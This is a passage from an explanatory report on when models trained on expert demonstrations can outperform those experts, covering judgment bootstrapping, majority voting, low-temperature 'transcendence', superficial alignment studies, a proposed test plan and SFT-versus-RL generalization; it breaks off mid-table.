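Goldberg's typical psychologist had $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. With these values in the equation, perfect consistency raised accuracy by about 0.07 and the lost knowledge lowered it by a little under 0.05, which leaves the small gain in the table. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of these psychologists' ratings, also indicates that the weighted sum missed something systematic, because models that accounted for the scatter of scores within a patient's profile fitted the ratings better.

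### How the method fares with real experts

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcome, and formulas that imitated those judgments correlated 0.64.

Most of the people in these tasks were novices, and the formulas' advantage was 0.11 for them but only 0.01 for experts. In the lens model, the average $C$ was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, which suggests that the advantage was smaller for experts because the formulas left out more of their valid knowledge. The advantage was also smaller when people had to find and assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. These averages come from published statistics, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only a test on new cases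 can establish how accurate a formula is.

An influential 1981 review by Colin Camerer concluded that the method works well across many kinds of task. That review included laboratory tasks, so Kaufmann and Wittmann limited theirs, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), to 52 tasks closer to real decisions. None of these tasks let people learn from feedback. The formulas did better than the people in 42 of them. Their average advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The margin of error for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the formulas may have no advantage over them. In one study, weather forecasters and their formulas were equally good at predicting temperature and rain. In another, managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed beat their formulas by 0.08.

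Whether a model beats the expert it imitates can depend on how the researcher prepares the cues. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) recounts a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. After Goldberg rescaled these ratios, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

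Dawes also describes his own 1971 test, which raises a question about what the formulas take from the expert. An admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to the psychology graduate programme, and lecturers later rated how the students were doing. The committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the lecturers', in a sample of just 23 students. Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate that a formula fitted to the committee's judgments improved the correlation by 0.06. But an equally weighted sum of each applicant's test score, grades and college selectivity reached 0.48 in the full group of 111 students, without using the committee's weights.

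Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had gone further and argued that even weighted sums with random weights are better than real judges, as long as someone has arranged each cue to point in the right direction. If so, much of the benefit comes from adding up cues consistently, and the expert's main contribution is knowing which cues matter. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn that fits this view. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their observations did.

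All these formulas had the advantage that a researcher had already chosen the cues. A language model trained on repaired analyses has to work out which features of a case matter, and it can pick the wrong ones, as the driving model did with the dashboard light. It can also learn complicated patterns that a weighted sum leaves out, so it may lose less of an expert's valid knowledge, but the same flexibility lets it learn the expert's inconsistency.

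### Pooling several experts

Averaging across experts also removes inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was more accurate than the typical psychologist's formula. Fitting a formula to that average did not improve accuracy further, because averaging had already raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89. The average was still less accurate than the best psychologist.

For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers decide whether an analysis is sound, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

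$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Together they are right 78.4% of the time. Five such reviewers reach 83.7%, and the figure approaches 100% as more join. This works only because each reviewer is right more often than not. Three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time do worse together, at 35.2%.

A majority can also do worse than its best member. Suppose the three statisticians from the earlier example, who are right in 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, vote on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote would be right in 78.8% of cases, well above their average of 70% but slightly below the best member's 80%.

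The gain disappears if the reviewers all make the same errors. Three reviewers who learned the same method from the same textbook might go wrong on the same analyses. They would then always vote the same way, so the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as each reviewer alone.

Real groups probably fall in between. If 20% of analyses contain a trap that catches every reviewer, and on the rest each reviewer is independently right 87.5% of the time, then each is still right 70% of the time overall ($0.8 \times 0.875$). A vote of three now reaches 76.6%, but even a vote of a thousand could not exceed 80%, because the traps catch all of them. We would have to measure how much experts' mistakes overlap in practice.

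Formulas have the same weakness. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that a formula fitted to several judges smooths out their individual quirks but reproduces any misconception they share about what a piece of information means.

### Why a faithful copy can't win and a low temperature can

Language models can take a vote of this kind without anyone designing them to. Zhang and colleagues call the result transcendence, meaning that a model scores higher than every single expert who produced its training data. A perfect copy of $k$ experts can't achieve it because, as noted earlier, the copy reproduces their mixture $\bar f$ and earns only their average score. To see why, let $p(x)$ be the chance of meeting case $x$, and $r(x,y)$ the score for giving answer $y$ to it. The copy's expected score is

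$$R(\bar f) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

The middle step replaces $\bar f$ with the average of the experts' probabilities and splits the sum into one part for each expert.

This argument fails at lower temperatures because the mixture changes. At temperature $\tau$, a language model raises each learned probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

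Suppose two statisticians each choose the right comparison group in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, one wrongly compares pupils by age and the other wrongly compares them by school. A model that imitates both equally gives the right comparison a probability of 40% and each wrong one 30%. At temperature 1, the model is right 40% of the time, the same as its teachers. At lower temperatures it does better than both of them. It is right 47% of the time at 0.5, about 90% at 0.1, and almost always near zero.

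Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model's expected score approaches what it would get by always choosing its most probable answer. If that limit is higher than the best expert's score, the model's expected score is also higher at every temperature below some threshold.

A model that imitates a single expert can do better than that expert if the expert's mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues show this for a teacher who usually gives the best answer and otherwise picks at random, much like Goldberg's psychologist having a bad day. If the statistician wrongly discards unusual data points in one analysis out of ten, and nothing in the analyses predicts when, then keeping the data points is always the likelier choice, and a model at a temperature near zero will always keep them. But if she discards them whenever the client is a hospital,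 discarding is the likelier choice for hospitals, and the model will always repeat her mistake in those analyses.

A low temperature therefore makes the model repeat an error more often when most of the experts make it. Suppose two of the three statisticians wrongly adjust for test scores from halfway through the tutoring programme. A model that imitates all three faithfully makes this mistake in two thirds of such cases, but near temperature zero it makes the mistake in all of them.

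### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games in the period they used. They limited one model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, another's to 1300 and a third's to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time, without a picture of the board, a list of rules or the players' ratings.

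To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

| Highest-rated players in the training data | Result at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Played at about 1500 |
| 1300 | Played at about 1500 |
| 1500 | Did not exceed its data |

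The first two models surpassed every player they had learned from, and did so only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came largely from a few important positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how each choice of move changed the chance of winning in 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Compared with temperature 1, a temperature near zero raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best more often, 29.6% of the time compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. The researchers suggest that a weak player may play sensibly until one serious blunder, and that if different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most popular.

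This also suggests why the third model gained nothing. A player rated 1000 may behave like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not behave like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' remaining errors could be things that none of them understands. To look for evidence, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred often. For a position with $m$ legal moves, where players choose move $y$ with frequency $f(y)$, the measure is

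$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 m}\sum_y f(y)\log_2 f(y)$$

It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. On average it was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

That fits the explanation, but there are only three datasets, and the measure can't distinguish scattered mistakes from a choice between several good moves. It also covers mainly openings and endgames, since most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Another possibility is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever its data. The two models that surpassed their players both stopped at about that level.

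A simulation in the same paper gives cleaner evidence for the role of diversity. Each of five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes using a slightly wrong version of the true rule, with errors drawn independently for each expert. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

The idea of a vote is also harder to apply to the middle of a chess game, because a position that occurs only once gets only one player's "vote". The model has to pool moves from positions it treats as similar, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that it does group positions in meaningful ways. The same would be true of the 1,000 repaired analyses, because a single statistician repaired each one. The statisticians' mistakes can cancel out only if the model groups together the cases that raise the same problem.

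With written answers, unlike chess moves, choosing the most probable token at each step, as a language model does near temperature zero, may not produce the conclusion that most experts would reach. If twenty statisticians each express a correct conclusion differently, while five who are wrong all use the same stock phrase, the model could produce the stock phrase. One way to avoid this is to sample many complete answers and take a vote on their conclusions. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work in which voting over a model's outputs improved its performance. Voting also requires deciding which answers reach the same conclusion, which is easy for numbers but harder for legal advice.

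Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the scores. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result shows that low temperatures reduce errors but not that the models outperformed those writers. They also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

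### Knowledge that no single expert has

A group can outperform its members by voting, by leaving each question to whoever knows most about it, or by combining what its members know. Abreu and colleagues divide transcendence in the same way, into skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

They tested all three with artificial experts and an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. One typical fact is that a character called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss. Because the facts were fictional, they could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Each artificial expert knew some facts correctly and, in the first two experiments, held false beliefs about the rest. The researchers had the experts write short paragraphs about their beliefs, trained a language model on those paragraphs, and tested how well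 it completed facts from the original list.

| Mode | What it requires | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | All experts cover the same topics, and their errors are independent | Over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know than about what they don't | Near-perfect accuracy from enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts |
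| Generalization | The model can combine facts from different experts | 34% accuracy on questions no expert could answer, or over 60% with a chain of thought |

In the denoising experiment, every expert had the same chance of knowing each fact, and false beliefs were random. An expert wrong about where Glimmerhold died might name any other place. When the experts were wrong 80% of the time, about 20 of the 100 would name the right place, while the other 80 scattered their answers over many wrong ones. The right answer was therefore usually the most common, so the model could learn it. The result required a temperature near zero, since accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of the individual experts. It also depended on the errors being scattered, but human experts who get something wrong often favour the same plausible alternative.

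Selection can work even when people who are not experts in a subject share the same misconceptions, because it relies on who answers which questions. Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert was equally likely to have handled any case. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and let $g(i \mid x)$ be the probability that the answer to case $x$ in the training data came from expert $i$. With two experts $a$ and $b$, a faithful copy can outperform both only if

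$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the score that expert $a$ would expect on case $x$. In words, the expert who is better at a given kind of case must also tend to be the one who handles it.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and half of all questions concern each field. Each alone would be right 70% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the answers in their own field, a model that copies them faithfully is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of the time, which is better than either expert, without any change in temperature. If the two divide the questions at random, the model is right only 70% of the time.

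The second experiment gave each expert areas of strength and varied how closely they kept to them. The more closely they did so, the more accurate the model became. A firm that collects demonstrations can arrange this by sending each case to the statistician who knows that kind of data best. If it assigns cases at random, errors may still cancel out, but it gives up this second source of improvement. Selection can't raise the model above the pooled ceiling described earlier, because at least one expert has to know the answer.

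Generalization can exceed that limit. In the third experiment, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither could say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The model learned single facts from all the experts, along with 80,000 two-step facts whose parts both lay within one expert's area. The test used two-step questions that combined facts from different experts' areas.

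The model answered 34% of these correctly, even though it knew the single facts almost perfectly. Guessing the most common name of the right type would have scored 20%, so it had learned to combine facts to some extent. Accuracy rose as the researchers added more two-step examples, but expressing the single facts in more varied ways raised it only to 37%.

Abreu and colleagues explain the value of two-step examples with an argument about simplicity. A model could memorise every two-step fact separately, or store the single facts and learn a rule for joining them. If $|D|$ is the number of two-step examples, $|F|$ the number of single facts and $\kappa$ the cost of the joining rule, then joining is the simpler solution once

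$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

A model biased toward simple solutions should then switch to the joining rule, which also works across experts. But the 80,000 examples far outnumber the 54,500 facts, so unless $\kappa$ is very large, the condition already held when the model got two thirds of the questions wrong. A bias toward simple solutions is evidently not enough to make a model combine knowledge reliably.

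Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. When the model first named Galadron Abyss and then the governor, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because each step is a question that some expert could answer. This is a reason to record intermediate conclusions in expert demonstrations as well as final ones. For instance, a cryptographer can build on a lawyer's finding that an algorithm counts as a controlled export.

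Every question in this invented world has an answer that a program can check, and joining two facts is a fixed procedure. Deciding whether a real embargo is justified would also require weighing the two experts' considerations against each other, and the artificial experts never demonstrated that kind of weighing. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model develops an ability it could not assemble from its teachers' existing knowledge.

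## How can we tell a learned skill from a copied style?

A model trained on the statisticians' 1,000 repairs will probably write like a statistician. It will report margins of error, put its headings in the usual order and avoid the word "caused". But it could still compare the wrong pupils. Researchers have tried several ways to separate skill from style, mostly on mathematics and factual questions, where they can check the answers.

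### Blind ratings against task scores

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small, freely available models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some reported that they had nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on roughly 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

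Benchmarks gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the varied conversations didn't improve the imitator's programming or general knowledge either, but it did change its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. That is close to ChatGPT's consistency with itself, since two of its answers to the same prompt agreed 83% of the time. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the imitator followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got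 the substance completely wrong.

The raters could judge only what they could see, and Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't check the answers. Replacing the crowd with a model doesn't solve this problem. Ratings by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, showed the same trends, and *MisMo*, a later analysis of training methods, found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

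Task scores also have a weakness, since they can depend on format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the test. Some of the gain from the 6,000 short answers may likewise come from learning to be brief. Even so, that gain closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT, so the study is evidence against low-cost broad imitation, but much weaker evidence against imitating one well-defined task.

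### A thousand examples, or none

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 examples. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

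Zhou and colleagues took this as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training the model to act as a helpful assistant) only teaches it which formats to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a fine-tuned assistant answer 1,000 prompts, then fed each answer token by token to the base model, the same model before fine-tuning, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. The assistant's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember".

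They then gave untuned models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in a polished style, instead of training them. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. An untuned Mistral model averaged 4.63, while its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. An untuned Llama 2 model of similar size averaged 4.33, slightly below its tuned version at 4.47. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that mathematics and programming might still need fine-tuning.

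The ratings in both studies have the weakness already described. Counting tokens has another, since a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give the example of a bakery bill of \$204 + \$160 + \$330. A fine-tuned model wrote the correct total, \$694. The original model's first choice for the first digit was 8, and that one changed token in a long answer would have made the bill \$200 too high. The original model had also read everything the tuned model had written up to that point. In the tutoring case, a model that would never have thought to compare pupils with similar earlier scores might continue the comparison quite easily once someone else had begun it.

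Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement from tuning was superficial. They took an untuned model and trained only its last layer, which turns the final internal representation into token probabilities, to mimic the tuned model. This can change which words the model picks, but not how it processes the text beforehand. Across two sizes of Llama 2, this training recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78% in truthfulness and 58% in school mathematics, and the rest required changes to earlier layers.

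However, calling everything the last layer can do "style" is a matter of definition. With the new layer, the model began its answers with phrases such as "To find the total cost" and worked step by step. This apparently stylistic habit raised its mathematics scores.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran a comparison missing from the LIMA paper. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They then measured accuracy and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were better.

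| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Factual questions needing several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the version that got far more answers wrong. On the factual questions, it preferred the more accurate version, so ratings don't always mislead. But someone who has only the ratings can't tell whether the preferred version is the more accurate one.

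Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more. They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. The hypothesis describes quite well how a model learns the form of an answer, which was most of what the 2023 studies had measured.

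### Damaging the demonstrations

If a model learns from the content of its demonstrations, damaging that content should make it learn less. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 long mathematical solutions by another AI model that included false starts, checks and changes of approach. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on either the correct solutions or damaged versions of them, then averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

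| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers or scrambled numbers did surprisingly little harm until every digit was random. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, even though each step was still sound. The model trained on shuffled solutions had clearly copied a style, since more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

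*The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with only ten examples. Fine-tuning raised the average score of its main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics tests from 37.8% to 64.0%. Ten examples with wrong answers still raised it to 62.6%, and ten with the steps out of order raised it to 52.4%. Ten examples with correct final answers but no steps cut it to 8.3%.

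They conclude that most of the improvement comes from matching a format rather than from better reasoning. But they use "format" to mean the step-by-step solution procedure, and working in steps is a large part of what most people would call reasoning. It also lets the model use more computation on the problem. Their results show that the ten examples taught the model no new mathematics, but not that it learned only to look competent.

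Neither experiment shows that correctness is unimportant in general. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain a single mistake among many sound steps. The models also knew much of the mathematics beforehand, so the examples didn't have to teach it. A model that doesn't already know why self-selected pupils make a bad comparison can hardly learn it from 1,000 repairs that make the same mistake. Wrong demonstrations of judgment could also do more harm than wrong solutions in mathematics, because the model is less likely to have learned the right answer elsewhere.

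Yang and colleagues also tested whether stronger teachers or more data helped, and whether other models benefited. Stronger teachers did not reliably produce better examples. The average score on four of the tests was 62.4% with two examples from each source, 65.3% with ten, and 64.2% with 2,500. The benefit also varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved only from 9.9% to 10.2% on a slightly larger set of tests, although its developer's fully trained version reached 37.8%.

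### Nothing learned, or an ability made usable

A large improvement from a handful of examples has two possible explanations. The model may have learned only a writing style, which made its answers more appealing but no more correct. Or it may already have had an ability it seldom used, and the examples made it use that ability reliably. LIMA's ratings fit both explanations. A rise in accuracy from 37.8% to 64.0% fits only the second, unless the original model was already solving the problems but losing marks for how it presented its answers.

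Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the second reading a precise form. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, written $C(T_\delta)$, as the length of the shortest computer program that performs at least that well. If the program may also use a model with parameters $\theta$, its length is $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

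$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The program must include whatever adapts the model to the task, such as training examples, changed parameters or a prompt. LIMA's thousand examples and Lin and colleagues' three can then both be measured by program length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but a short one with it.

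Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs for mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was sometimes enough for strong performance. They also found that pretrained models could perform strongly, but that reaching their best performance took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers trained the models further, programs a thousandth of that length or less could achieve the same performance.

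On this account, the later training added something substantial even though the model could already have reached the same performance, because an ability that takes a gigabyte of instructions to bring out is of little use. The measure doesn't settle how short a program must be to count as "superficial", and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a cutoff.

A more practical check is to give the original model many attempts. Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well in one attempt as the original models did in 2 to 16 attempts with a perfect judge picking the best. Models that rarely solved a problem even in eight attempts gained little from fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the demonstrations mostly helped the models produce correct solutions more often.

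A model can also get better at using facts that weren't in its pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after their model's training data ended. When the prompt included the relevant event, the original model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71% correctly. The fine-tuning can't have exposed stored knowledge of those events. It might have taught the model to combine facts or made an existing ability to do so more reliable, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

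A model's failure to show a skill is even harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues put two worked examples in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt, its score on a set of school problems fell from 57.7% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on ten examples raised its score above 80%. If they had tried only prompting, they might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### Changing the questions

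Another approach is to change the test instead of the training. Yang and colleagues describe two such experiments. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in different numbers, and every model they tested did worse on some versions. MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues, made more demanding changes to harder problems. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 points for a version of Google's Gemini 2.0. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

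Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method unchanged, so it should make little difference to a model that has learned the method, apart from slips when the arithmetic is more awkward. If the change is more demanding, a lower score could simply mean that the new question is harder, so it helps to have people attempt both versions. We would also need to test the model before and after fine-tuning to find out what fine-tuning contributed, because the model may already have been sensitive to such changes.

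Steady performance on altered questions isn't conclusive either if they all call for the same procedure. The most informative alterations keep a question looking the same but change what the right answer depends on. *From Harm to Help* (2025) studied prompts that contain a worked example and found that models often treat a new question as equivalent if its wording is similar. They copy the example's intermediate steps and sometimes its conclusion. A model trained on repairs could likewise apply them to cases that only look similar.

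### A test plan for the statisticians' repairs

If the firm fine-tunes a model on its 1,000 repairs and wants to know what the model learned, it needs to test the model on new cases. Preferably, statisticians who made none of the repairs would write these cases, and the usual fix should be wrong in at least some of them.

| New case | Sound response | Likely response of a model that copies |
|---|---|---|
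| A hospital compares patients who chose a treatment with patients who refused it | Compare patients who were equally ill beforehand | Misses the flaw, because there are no pupils or test scores |
| A district gave out tutoring places by lottery and found a clear gap of eight points | Accept that tutoring helped | Explains the gap away |
| The only earlier scores date from halfway through the programme | Leave the scores out and state what the data can't settle | Adjusts for them anyway |
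| The original tutoring question arrives as a rambling email | Make the original repair | Leaves the repair out, because the layout is unfamiliar |

The firm can invent the data for some cases, so that it knows the true effect of tutoring and can check the model's estimate against it. These invented cases cover only flaws that the designers thought of, so the test must also include real cases.

For each answer, graders should first see only a short form listing the comparison the model chose, the size of the effect, the margin of error and the conclusion. They shouldn't know which model filled it in. Having them rate the full report separately would show how much polished writing affects their ratings. At least two experts should grade each case, because experts are inconsistent.

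The score of the fine-tuned model means little without others to compare it with. The firm could test these versions on the same cases:

| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| The original model, with a style guide and three repairs in its prompt | Whether training was necessary at all |
| A model fine-tuned on 1,000 routine reports by the same statisticians, in which nothing needed repair | House style and general practice in writing reports |
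| A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 cases with the flawed analyses kept, but rewritten in the statisticians' style | Subject matter, headings and tone, without the statisticians' decisions |
| The original model with only its last layer retrained to mimic the fully trained model | Changes in word choice, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
| A model fine-tuned on the actual repairs | |

The second and third versions matter most, and the firm should give them as much text and training as the last version. Neither is a perfect control. Routine reports give a model no practice with flawed data, while polished versions of flawed analyses may teach it to make mistakes and so exaggerate the benefit of the real repairs. If the real repairs work much better than both, style is an unlikely explanation.

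Suppose the original model handles 20% of the new cases soundly, the model trained on routine reports handles 40%, and the model trained on repairs handles 70%. Then 20 of the 50 points gained come with the style and general practice that routine reports also teach, and the other 30 depend on the repairs. With 100 cases, the margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 13 points, so the result would be clear. The firm would need several hundred cases to detect a 10-point difference.

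To find out whether the repairs taught something new or made an old ability usable, the firm can pick a few cases that the trained model now handles well and have the original model try each one 100 times. If the original model sometimes makes the right comparison, it already had the ability. If it never does, its success rate on that case is probably below 3%, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time has only about a 5% chance of failing all 100 attempts ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). A better prompt might still bring out the ability, so the firm should repeat the test with several prompts, including a direct question about how the two groups differed beforehand.

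The average over all the cases could hide the most important result. A model that does much better on the hospital case and worse on the lottery has learned to treat every gap between groups as suspect. The firm could add to its training data sound analyses that the statisticians left unchanged, so that the model also learns when no repair is needed.

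## Under what conditions do demonstrations teach something that transfers?

The best-known claim about this question is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model further, by imitation or by reinforcement, then changed the task. Many researchers have since repeated the title as a general rule. Verma similarly believes that a model trained on demonstrations copies the expert's path without learning why it was good or what to do when no example fits.

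### The case that imitation only memorises

Chu and colleagues used two tasks, each with a text-only version and a version with images. In a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations so that it would answer in a usable format. They then trained one copy with more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL) computation, using a program to score the RL copy's answers.

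| What changed after training | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text: jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images: the same change | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text: "left" and "right" replace compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images: the same change | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, images: red suits replace black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
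| Navigation, images: other cities replace New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The text-only navigator could already use "left" and "right" quite well, but training it to imitate further demonstrations that used compass directions almost wiped out that ability.

The evidence that RL generalizes is more mixed. RL added only about three points in the card game when the values changed. It also depended on imitation, because every RL run without SFT beforehand failed. The untuned model's responses were long and unfocused, so the program had no clear answer to score.

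The demonstrations also had a weakness, because every training prompt for the card game gave the court cards the same value. A model that ignored this instruction would have had the same loss as one that followed it. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the same game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models trained on fixed instructions kept applying the old meaning when the instructions changed. Varying the instructions during training largely solved the problem without lowering scores on the original task.

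Fixed instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Chu and colleagues trained with RL were also trained on a single rule and still did better. But the firm could easily avoid fixed instructions by varying the ones that accompany its 1,000 repairs.

### What happens over a long training run

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long chains of thought. They built a dataset that included them, using 20,480 mathematics problems. The "expert" was a larger AI model, Qwen3-32B, rather than a person. It wrote solutions that included false starts and checks, and a program discarded any with a wrong final answer.

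They fine-tuned several pretrained models on these solutions. One pass through the data gave the usual result, a large gain in mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere. They then continued for eight passes, or 640 training steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, with the trained scores averaged over three runs. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

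| Training steps | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average length of GPQA-Diamond answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 tokens |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 tokens |
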